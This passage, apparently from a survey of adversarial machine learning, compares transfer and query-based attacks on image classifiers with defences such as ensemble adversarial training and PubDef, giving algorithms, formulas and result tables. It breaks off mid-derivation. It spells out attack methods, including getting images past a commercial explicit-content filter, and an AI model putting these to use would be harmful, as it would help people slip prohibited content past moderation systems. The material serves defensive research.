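In 2017, the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) ran a competition that tested such defences against attacks their designers had not seen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' account, describes 91 programs designed to cause any error, 65 designed to cause a chosen error, and 107 defences. Each attack program received images and a perturbation limit between 4 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and returned perturbed images without querying the defences. A defence's score was its accuracy on the images from all the attacks.

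The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round. It scored 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model's weights, and many competitors built on it, both as attackers and as defenders. Two months later, in the final round, the model alone ranked 56th. The organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most:

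| Defence in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoisers in front of four classifiers | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding in front of the released model | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random perturbation in front of the released model | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released model alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average is a poor measure of security because a real attacker would not choose at random from 156 programs. Many of the contest's attacks were weak, and even the best program for causing a chosen error succeeded only 40% of the time.

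The worst-case column is harsh for a different reason, which is that some attackers had the released weights. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning attack, lists eight surrogate models, including the three ensemble-trained networks. The attack was white-box only for the released model. That model's 1.9% therefore shows what happens when a defender publishes the weights, and is weaker evidence about transfer.

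The winning defence was trained on surrogate perturbations. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team gathered examples from 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on groups of models. They trained a denoiser for each of four classifiers, two of which were ensemble-trained networks, and averaged the classifiers' outputs. The 14 attacks broadly covered what other teams submitted, but at least one submitted attack still reduced the defence's accuracy to 11.8%.

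### Stronger transfer attacks

Iterative attacks transferred badly in 2017 because each extra step fitted the perturbation more closely to details of the surrogate's loss that other models did not share. Later attacks still used many steps, but the steps were less specific to the surrogate.

The contest's winning attack used momentum, meaning each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) added random resizing and padding of the image before each gradient computation. This raised the average success rate against leading contest defences and the official baselines from 66.4% to 73.0%.

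In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) asked why defended models were still harder to fool. They mapped the image regions that drove each model's predictions and found that ordinary models relied on similar regions, while defended models relied on different ones. A perturbation tuned to one ordinary model's regions would therefore miss a defended model's. To address this, they looked for a single perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image.

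Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. But convolutional networks respond almost identically to an image shifted by a few pixels, so the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly the original gradient. Averaging the gradients after shifting them back is then the same as blurring a single gradient with a fixed kernel W:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(h(x),y)\big)$$

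The equation shows the single-step version. The strongest attack ran for ten steps and combined the blur, a 15-by-15 Gaussian kernel, with momentum and random resizing. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on four ordinary models, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and tested them on 1,000 contest images. The table gives the share of attacked images that each ensemble-trained model misclassified.

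| Attack computed on four ordinary models | Inception v3, two outside sources | Inception v3, three outside sources | Inception ResNet v2, two outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Momentum, random resizing and blurring | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The same attack fooled the contest's winning denoiser 82.6% of the time, up from 4.9% for FGSM. Over eight defences its average was 82%.

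Two of the attackers' four surrogates were Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, the architectures that had supplied much of the defender's training data. An attack computed on Inception v3 alone caused the first ensemble-trained network to misclassify 46.9% of images, even though that network had trained on perturbations from an Inception v3. The defender had anticipated the source model but not the attack algorithm. The domain-adaptation theorem gave no guarantee here because the new attack was, in its terms, "much stronger" than the single-step training examples. Using several surrogates now helped as well. Against Inception ResNet v2, the full attack succeeded 37.4% of the time when computed on Inception v3 and 78.0% when computed on all four surrogates.

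Researchers still use the ensemble-trained networks as test targets. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a 10.30% gain in success rate against adversarially trained Inception models when its perturbations come from transformers, a newer type of network. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) includes two ensemble-trained targets in its tests of a more efficient way to attack many surrogates. An ensemble attack using only momentum fooled these two targets 41.9% and 27.7% of the time, compared with about 78% for two undefended convolutional networks. But it also fooled two undefended vision transformers only 29.9% and 33.9% of the time, so a mismatch between surrogate and target can produce this much resistance without adversarial training.

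White-box adversarial training has held up better against these methods. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet defences with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of Dong and colleagues' budget. One of the strongest transfer attacks, which also varies the surrogate's weights, succeeded 87.39% of the time on a standard model but 2.17% of the time on a network that Salman and colleagues had trained in 2020 with white-box adversarial training. A decoupled defence should be judged against that result, and its main advantage is that it loses less clean accuracy.

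### PubDef: choosing sources as a game

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a public source model and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks a model to deploy. The defender tries to maximize accuracy on the attacked images, while the attacker tries to minimize it.

In the simplest version, the attacker has four source models and one algorithm, PGD. The defender trains four specialists, each on perturbations from one source. Testing every specialist against every source gives a four-by-four payoff matrix R. The diagonal entries are high because each specialist faces the source it trained on, but many of the off-diagonal entries are much lower.

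If the defender always deployed the same specialist, the attacker would choose a source that it handles badly. So the defender does better by choosing at random. Write π_D and π_A for the probabilities with which the two players choose. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that a best pair of strategies exists, and linear programming finds it:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\,\min_{\pi_A}\;\pi_D^{\top} R\,\pi_A \;=\; 73.0\%$$

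In a hypothetical case, two specialists are each 96% accurate against attacks from their own source and 50% accurate against attacks from the other. A defender who picks between them by a coin toss averages (96 + 50)/2 = 73% accuracy, whichever source the attacker uses.

A single network can do better than a random choice of specialists if it is trained on attacks from all four sources at once. Training minimises the decoupled training objective, with clean images added and an adjustable weight for each source. With equal weights, the network reached 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% accuracy against the four sources. Its lowest accuracy is 17 points above the equilibrium of the simpler game. PubDef uses rules of thumb to choose the weights and the sources because no efficient method is known for solving this larger game exactly.

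Training on every public model would be expensive. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify which differences between source models matter, and found that the training procedure mattered most. They sorted public models into four groups:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training under the ℓ∞ norm
- adversarial training under the ℓ2 norm
- training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur

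PubDef uses one source from each group. The defender starts with the most robust public model in each of the three robust groups and any ordinary model. After training, the defender tests the network against transfer attacks from all the public models, and swaps a source for another member of its group if the other model's attacks do more damage. CIFAR-10 needed no swap, while CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet needed one each. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had only three groups because few suitable ℓ2-trained models were public.

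### Results against 264 transfer attacks

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models, half ordinary and half robust, and ran 11 attack algorithms on each. The algorithms included momentum, random resizing, the translation-invariant method and combinations of these. PubDef was trained on three or four of the resulting 264 attacks. The table reports accuracy against the most damaging attack, a stricter standard than the contest's average. "Adversarial training" refers to the best public model with PubDef's architecture and white-box adversarial training.

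| Dataset | Clean: undefended | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: PubDef | Worst attack: adversarial training | Worst attack: PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

The undefended networks scored 0% on all three datasets. The text of the PubDef paper gives 62.3% for ImageNet, while the table above has 63.0%, because the two figures come from networks trained with different losses. The first network gave all the sources equal weight, and the second shifted weight during training towards the sources that currently caused the most loss. Picking one source at random for each batch worked well on CIFAR-10 but gave 58.6% on ImageNet.

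PubDef's 18-point gain on CIFAR-100 is measured against white-box adversarial training. Its lead over the best earlier defence is closer to 12 points, because TRS, which combines several networks with dissimilar gradients, reached 39.1% on that dataset when it was combined with adversarial training.

The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet baselines have another problem. For each dataset, the attacker's list of public models includes a network from the same paper and with the same architecture as the baseline. Unless the researchers left those networks out when they attacked the baselines, the worst "transfer" attack may have been a white-box attack on an identical copy. That would be a fair test for an operator who deploys a downloaded model, but it would understate how well a privately trained network resists transfer. The low success rate that Djilani and colleagues measured on a 2020 defence from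 the same Salman paper also suggests that the baseline results understate this resistance. CIFAR-10 does not have this problem, so its 20-point gain is the most reliable of the three comparisons.

PubDef lost little accuracy on attacks it had not trained on. Against PGD attacks from the source models used in training, its accuracy was 90.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.6% on CIFAR-100 and 70.6% on ImageNet. When both the source and the algorithm were new, the worst results were 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points lower, respectively. The attacks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were not entirely new, because the defender had consulted attacks from all the public models when deciding on a swap.

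This outcome is very different from that of the ensemble-trained Inception models, although both defences used only a few sources. PubDef trained on a multi-step attack, and its sources included robust models. Its tests also included the translation-invariant method. The most damaging attack on ImageNet combined that method with momentum, random resizing and a technique that mixes in other images. Plain PGD was usually above average among the 11 algorithms, so training on PGD may have covered most of what the elaborate ones could do. The two sets of experiments also differ in many other ways, including the perturbation budget, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

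These results apply only to attackers who send a transferred image and try nothing else. White-box PGD defeats the same network completely, and query attacks defeat it unless the operator adds a separate defence.

### Kinds of training matter more than the number of sources

Using 8, 12 or all 24 public models as sources, instead of four, raised PubDef's accuracy under attack by only about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and cost about 1 point of clean accuracy. Leaving out an entire group could be far more damaging:

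| Sources used on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the worst attack | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 88.6% | – |
| Without the ordinary model | 83.4% | −5.2 |
| Without the ℓ∞ model | 80.6% | −8.0 |
| Without the ℓ2 model | 60.1% | −28.5 |
| Without the corruption-robust model | 56.9% | −31.7 |

In each case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the test with an extra source from another group, to keep the total at four. The pattern remained, although the loss from omitting the corruption-robust model shrank noticeably.

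Results with randomly selected sources support the same conclusion. When the researchers drew four sources without balancing them across groups, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.9%, which is below white-box adversarial training. Drawing one at random from each group raised it to 77.3%. Choosing the right member of each group added the remaining 11 points.

Tramèr and colleagues found that varying the source models hardly mattered. This is compatible with PubDef's finding, because the outside models Tramèr and colleagues used were all ordinary networks with different architectures, which PubDef's classification puts in a single group.

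Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks against 163 target models, using other models as surrogates. The attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended surrogates reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49.2 points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than undefended surrogates did. On ImageNet, the two gaps were 25 and 1.7 points.

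The gap for defended targets looks small because few transfer attacks on them succeed, but it can be large in relative terms. Fenaux and colleagues found that tests with only undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised success rates against robust ImageNet models by 6.49 points on average. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a similar pattern for systems assembled from separate parts. Attacks transferred weakly from an ordinary image encoder to a robust one. Even between systems that shared some parts, attacks transferred well only when the parts that differed had learned similar sensitivities from robust training.

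A defender who trains only on perturbations from ordinary models therefore prepares for attackers who use the wrong surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues instead conclude that an operator may gain by concealing whether a model is defended, because the attacker then has to guess which kind of surrogate to use. PubDef does not depend on such secrecy, and its test assumes that the attacker knows the defence and picks the best of the 264 attacks.

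*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also varies the source of its training perturbations, but uses them to train a separate denoiser and leaves the target classifier unchanged. The denoiser estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. A denoiser trained only on perturbations from the target works much less well when the attacker uses another surrogate, so *MAPE* changes the source after every small batch. Models whose output scores differ strongly from the current source's are more likely to come next, as are models that training has used less often. With a 34-layer ResNet as the target, the defence rates averaged over attacks are 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The 95.3% for the contest's winning denoiser is the same kind of average, but PubDef's results are worst-case figures and so are not comparable.

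### Why training on four attacks covers 260 others

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space allowed by the perturbation budget. If so, a network could learn to handle most of them from a few examples. White-box perturbations can lie anywhere in that space, which would explain why PubDef does not stop them.

Each network in the first experiments was trained on a single source. Training on either the ℓ2 source or the corruption-robust source kept accuracy above 55% against the worst of all the attacks. The ℓ2 source also gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, and the corruption-robust source gave over 80% against attacks from ordinary models. But training on an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against attacks from the ℓ2 group.

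They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of perturbations of the same CIFAR-10 image. A cosine of 1 means two perturbations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group, 0.24 within the ℓ2 group and 0.17 between the two. These perturbations are much more similar than random sign patterns on an image of this size, which would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The averages fit the finding that ℓ2 training protects against ℓ∞ attacks, but they can't explain why ℓ∞ training fails to protect against ℓ2 attacks, since cosine similarity is symmetric.

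Within the ordinary group, the average was only 0.04. PubDef resists attacks from ordinary models very well even though it trained on at most one of the 12, so similar directions cannot explain that resistance. Sitawarin and colleagues note that the ordinary group contains 12 models and each robust group only four, which may lower the ordinary group's average, possibly by a considerable amount. Two attacks on the same model tend to have similar directions, and with 11 attacks per model, about 23% of the pairs in a group of four models come from the same model, compared with 8% in a group of 12.

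A second experiment measured how many independent directions account for most of the variation among the perturbations. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 directions covered 90% of the variance in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups. Each of those groups contributes only 44 perturbations per image, which can span at most 44 directions, so 15 is a smaller reduction than a comparison with the image's 3,072 pixel values would suggest. The result shows some clustering among the attacks tested, but it cannot show that attacks outside the collection would fall into the same cluster.

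Sitawarin and colleagues also tested whether making a network's gradients differ from those of the public models is enough to stop transferred attacks. They adapted the TRS method to do this, holding the public models fixed. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 86.1% accuracy on clean images and 49.9% under the worst attack, compared with PubDef's 88.6% under the worst attack. Training directly on the transferred perturbations worked better than trying to prevent transfer through the gradients.

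### Attackers outside the test

The 264 attacks each used one surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues also built three ensembles of four public models, one from each group, and ran all 11 algorithms on them. PubDef's accuracy against the strongest of these 33 attacks was 91.7%, so the ensembles lowered accuracy less than the strongest single-surrogate attack did. Tramèr and colleagues found something similar in 2017, before better algorithms made ensembles far more effective against their networks.

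The PubDef paper leaves more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work, though some were already available. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) presents one that adjusts each surrogate's influence during the attack, which improved the average success rate on CIFAR-10 by more than 15% over an earlier ensemble method. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that success rises predictably with the number of surrogates, on targets that include several modern architectures. Neither paper tests PubDef, but both suggest that an ensemble of four surrogates is a fairly weak attack.

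PubDef's threat model also excludes attackers who train their own surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could assemble a training set, perhaps using the target to label it, and might then bypass the defence. Such an attacker could even follow the PubDef recipe to train a closely matched surrogate, which the surveys of transfer suggest would be a good choice. The closest evidence suggests otherwise, since Tramèr and colleagues did not succeed when they attacked one ensemble-trained Inception v3 with perturbations computed on the other. However, they used the algorithms of 2017, and the same two networks later failed on more than 80% of images when Dong and colleagues attacked them from ordinary surrogates.

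## Experiments on image classifiers when the attacker can query

PubDef resists transfer attacks better than white-box adversarial training does, but it is far less accurate when the attacker can send 1,000 queries per image. Older experiments found a similar weakness in ensemble adversarial training. Adding noise to the inputs restores most of PubDef's accuracy under query attack because it makes adversarial examples harder to find, though they still exist. The noise also lowers accuracy on clean images.

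### Estimating the gradient from scores

The attacker in the two-feature example measured the target's gradient by changing one feature at a time. The general method, called finite differences, compares the losses after raising and lowering one input value by a small amount h. In the notation of *Output Randomization* (2021), the estimated slope for input value i is

$$g_i = \frac{L\big(f(x+he_i)\big) - L\big(f(x-he_i)\big)}{2h}$$

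where eᵢ changes only the i-th value. After measuring every value, the attacker takes an ordinary FGSM or PGD step with the estimated gradient in place of the real one. The slopes come from the target's own answers, so the attacker never has to guess which way a surrogate would point.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per value, and ten steps take 61,440. *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes the number of queries the basic attack needs as prohibitive.

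Bhagoji, He and colleagues, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, reduced the cost by measuring several values at once. They chose a random group S of k values, raised them all together, lowered them all together, and gave every member of the group the average slope:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2hk}$$

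Here v is 1 for values in the group and 0 elsewhere. With groups of eight, ten steps take 7,680 queries instead of 61,440. If the slopes in a group have different signs, some values move the wrong way. On an undefended 32-layer ResNet, grouping lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 66.8% with a single step, but only from 100% to 99.0% with ten steps. Choosing new random groups at each step probably corrects many of the earlier mistakes.

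A third method measures the slope along a random direction r, which takes two queries however large the image is. The attacker multiplies r by the measured slope and uses the result as a rough gradient. If the entries of r are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the rough gradients average out to the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r\cdot\nabla_x L)\,r\big] = \nabla_x L$$

Each estimate is very noisy, so the attack needs many small steps. On the same ResNet, it succeeded 88.0% of the time with 7,680 queries.

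Bhagoji and colleagues also ran the grouped version against a commercial system, Clarifai's filter for explicit images. With a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, they first got 16 of 21 images past the filter. Using smaller groups and more steps, they raised the total to 20. Successful attacks took 228 queries on average.

### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped gradients altogether. Their score-based attack works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget:

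1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel, shift each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the perturbation across the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Send the new image to the target and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the new square if the margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

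The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes large changes first and then refines them. The attacker learns from each query only whether the latest change helped. However, every query also tests a full-sized change that might succeed, whereas finite-difference methods use most queries on tiny probes. On VGG-16, an undefended ImageNet network, the median successful attack took one query, so the random stripes alone were often enough.

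Squares work well because convolutional networks apply small filters to patches of the image. For a given area, a square covers the largest number of whole patches, and a uniform colour shift makes its pixels act together. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that scattered the changed pixels at random and gave each its own sign. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's sign-flipping attack needed 129. The budget in these tests was 0.05 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 13 on a 0–255 one.

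Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a convergence result that helps explain why a surrogate is unnecessary. For a smooth loss, they prove that random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, provided that the random changes δ satisfy two conditions. One limits their size. The other is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\langle \delta, v\rangle| \;\ge\; \tilde{C}\,\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert_2 \quad\text{for every direction } v$$

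where γ is the step size and C̃ is a positive constant. The condition says that random changes have some overlap, on average, with every possible direction. Whichever way the target's gradient points, some of the changes will therefore lower the margin, and the answers show the attacker which ones to keep. The proof covers a variant with independent signs inside each square and ignores the perturbation budget, so it is only a partial account of the attack used in practice.

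Gradient masking does little to stop Square Attack, because the attack makes large changes and never estimates a gradient. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network under an ℓ∞ budget. When the attacker instead had an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, white-box PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 69.2%, or 36.0% with 100 restarts. Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% with at most 10,000 queries.

The same network resisted Square Attack under the ℓ∞ budget it had been trained on. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave the attack 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, up to a million queries per image, and accuracy was still 88.25%. The best white-box attack at the time had reduced it to 88.13%. So an attacker with enough queries can almost match a white-box attacker, but neither finds many adversarial examples when few exist within the budget.

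### Searching with labels alone

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives photo-tagging apps as an example of services that show labels but no scores. Small probes around the original image are useless against such services, as in the two-feature example.

Decision-based attacks avoid this problem by starting from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as a photograph of something else. The attacker moves it towards the original image and uses binary search to find the boundary where the label changes. Near that boundary, a small change to the image can change the label, so the attacker learns from each query which side of the boundary the changed image is on.

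HopSkipJump, a common attack of this kind, turns these answers into a direction. It sends B small random probes r₁, …, r_B around a boundary point x′ and computes

$$u = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} s_b\, r_b$$

with s_b = 1 if the target still misclassifies the probe and −1 if it gives the correct label. The average u points roughly away from the correct region. The attack steps in that direction, moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats. The perturbation usually shrinks with each round.

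Bhagoji and colleagues report that an early attack that moved along the decision boundary took up to 1.2 million queries. Later versions need far fewer. Djilani and colleagues describe SignFlip, which repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, using only the predicted label to judge the result.

### PubDef under query attack

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against Square Attack, first without any defence against queries. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with accuracy under the worst of the 264 transfer attacks.

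| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Worst transfer attack | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |

When the attacker switches from the best transfer attack to 1,000 queries, PubDef loses almost 80 points and the network with white-box adversarial training loses 1.5. Testing only transfer attacks would therefore rank the two defences in the wrong order for an operator who expects attackers to query the model.

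PubDef slows the search. It is 18.6 points more accurate than the undefended network at 100 queries but only 8.6 points more accurate at 1,000, and the trend suggests that a longer search would remove most of the remaining lead. One would expect this pattern if the training had removed the adversarial examples that surrogate attacks find but left others within the perturbation budget. White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, which confirms that other adversarial examples remain.

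The results on the other two datasets differ in size:

| Network | CIFAR-100, 100 queries | CIFAR-100, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 100 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 9.1% | 1.8% | 49.9% | 17.9% |
| PubDef | 13.5% | 0.3% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| White-box adversarial training | 55.9% | 41.0% | 58.4% | 57.6% |

On CIFAR-100, PubDef gives no protection against 1,000 queries. On ImageNet, the three networks have similar accuracy after 100 queries, partly because the adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of only 63.0%. An attack with 1,000 queries makes PubDef misclassify about 59% of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, compared with about 9% for the adversarially trained network.

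How much this matters depends on how many inputs come from attackers. On CIFAR-10, PubDef would still classify more inputs correctly overall as long as fewer than about 16% of inputs came from attackers with 1,000 queries each. An operator who filters photo tags might accept that tradeoff, but it is much less attractive where one successful attack does serious harm.

Hiding the scores helps, though PubDef remains the weaker defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Sitawarin and colleagues gave two decision-based attacks, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, 1,000 queries per image and measured the average size of the perturbations they found. Larger perturbations mean a more robust network. On the 0–255 pixel scale, the averages are:

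| Network | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.0 | 5.3 | 50.9 | 30.2 |
| PubDef | 11.9 | 10.1 | 46.3 | 40.9 |
| White-box adversarial training | 39.3 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 42.4 |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef makes the attacker's average perturbation 1.7 times as large as for the undefended network, while white-box adversarial training makes it 5.6 times as large. The average perturbation against PubDef is 11.9, above the common budget of 8, but an average does not show how many images have perturbations below it.

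The HopSkipJump results on ImageNet reveal little about the defences. All three averages are near 50, many times the budgets usually used to test ImageNet defences, and the undefended network appears to be the most robust. More likely, 1,000 queries were too few for the attack to make much progress on such large images. GeoDA made more progress on the undefended network, and PubDef was nearly as robust as white-box adversarial training against GeoDA.

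### Ensemble adversarial training under query attack

Bhagoji and colleagues had already tested Tramèr and colleagues' method against queries, on smaller networks than the original Inception models. Their ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 network was a 32-layer ResNet. Half of each training batch was clean, and half was FGSM examples from an undefended copy of the network, a smaller convolutional network or the network in training. They compared it with a network trained only on its own FGSM examples and one trained on its own iterative examples. The perturbation budget was 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The last three columns give the share of images that each network misclassified under attack, including those it also misclassified without an attack.

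| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | One step, 6,144 queries | Ten steps, 61,440 queries | Ten steps in groups, about 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.4% | 86.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| FGSM on itself | 92.1% | 8.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Ensemble | 91.7% | 12.2% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Iterative on itself | 79.1% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 42.4% |

An attack with one estimated gradient step barely raised the ensemble-trained network's error rate above the 8.3% it has on clean images, but an attack with ten steps succeeded every time. White-box attacks had nearly the same success rates, 13.3% with one step and 100% with ten, so keeping the weights secret forced this attacker to make queries but did not make its attacks less successful.

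Of the three defended networks, the one trained on iterative examples did worst against the one-step attack and best against the ten-step attack. But its clean accuracy was poor, and Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that the network was too small for this kind of training. The advantage of iterative training was much clearer on MNIST, where every network had clean accuracy above 99%. The iterative finite-difference attack made the ensemble-trained network misclassify 96.4% of images and the iteratively trained one 11.6%.

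Ensemble training did increase the number of queries needed to attack a network on MNIST. With about 8,000 queries instead of 62,720, the best gradient-estimation attack on the ensemble-trained network succeeded 51.0% of the time. With the same number of queries, the grouped attack succeeded 98.4% of the time against an undefended network with the same architecture.

Part of the protection against single-step attacks came from gradient masking. Bhagoji and colleagues took a small random step before estimating the gradient, a remedy from Tramèr and colleagues. On the MNIST network trained with its own FGSM examples, this raised the single-step attack's success rate from 2.8% to 32.2%. A defender who tries only one small-probe attack could therefore mistake masking for robustness to query-based attacks.

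### White-box adversarial training on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues tested white-box adversarial training more broadly. In their first experiment, they ran nine transfer attacks and four query-based attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

Square Attack and SignFlip use only the target's outputs, while BASES and TREMBA also use surrogates. BASES attacks a weighted group of ten surrogates and adjusts the weights based on the target's outputs, so it searches over ten numbers instead of every pixel. TREMBA uses surrogates to train a network that generates perturbations, then queries the target to search over that network's input, which is much smaller than the image.

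With ordinary surrogates, both hybrids did much worse on the defended network than on the undefended one. BASES fell from 81.1% success to 2.8%, and TREMBA fell from 89.6% to 3.6%. The queries could not make up for misleading surrogates. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded 16.1% of the time on the defended network.

The paper is unclear about Square Attack's success on the undefended network. Its summary gives 79.0%, but the main text seems to attribute a 79% rate to a separate test with four times the perturbation budget and twice the queries. Sitawarin and colleagues' PubDef experiments support the summary, since 1,000 queries overturned about 78% of an undefended ResNet-50's correct predictions. Their results are less consistent with the paper's for the defended network, since their adversarially trained ResNet-50, from the same 2020 paper by Salman and colleagues, lost only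 9% of its correct predictions.

A second experiment covered nine defended networks, including much larger ones that Liu and colleagues trained with extensive pre-training and data augmentation. The table gives success rates for three of the nine. AutoAttack is a standard set of mostly white-box attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (Salman) | ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | Swin-L (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten transfer attacks | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
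| BASES, ordinary surrogates | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA, ordinary surrogates | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip, 1,000 queries | 4.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 16.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | 43.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

Queries still help the attacker, since Square Attack, which uses them, succeeded more than five times as often as the best transfer attack on each of these networks. But white-box adversarial training limits what any search can find, and the AutoAttack results show roughly where that limit is. A better or longer query attack could close some of the gap between the last two rows.

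More computation barely helped the hybrid attacks. Quadrupling TREMBA's computation budget on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised its success rate from 3.6% to 5.2%, and BASES did not improve. Raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 helped more. TREMBA then succeeded 32.7% of the time, and 37.8% with twice as many queries. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which describes BASES better than TREMBA.

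The hybrids worked better when their surrogates matched the target's robustness. When BASES used two adversarially trained surrogates, its success against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, higher than Square Attack's 8.7%. BASES adjusted its weights only about 20 times, so it needed far fewer queries than Square Attack. The surrogates were an unusually good match, because one was a smaller Swin network that Liu and colleagues had trained with the same kind of defence. Switching to these surrogates reduced BASES's success on the undefended ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%.

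An ensemble that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one was the exception among the defences. AutoAttack succeeded against it 25.5% of the time, slightly less often than against any other network in the study. BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded 4.8% of the time, more often than against any of the others, including a small ResNet-18 that was far more vulnerable to AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues suspect that BASES did better here because the ordinary surrogates resembled the ordinary half of the ensemble.

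### Why noise disrupts the search

To resist query attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues combined PubDef with a 2021 defence by Qin and colleagues that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input before the network classifies it. Sending the same image twice then gives slightly different scores. An attacker who compares two similar images can't tell whether the score changed because of the pixels or the noise.

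A linear model gives a sense of scale. Suppose the score depends on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of size m, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.01 on a 0–1 pixel scale. The noise in the score then has standard deviation

$$\sigma m\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55m$$

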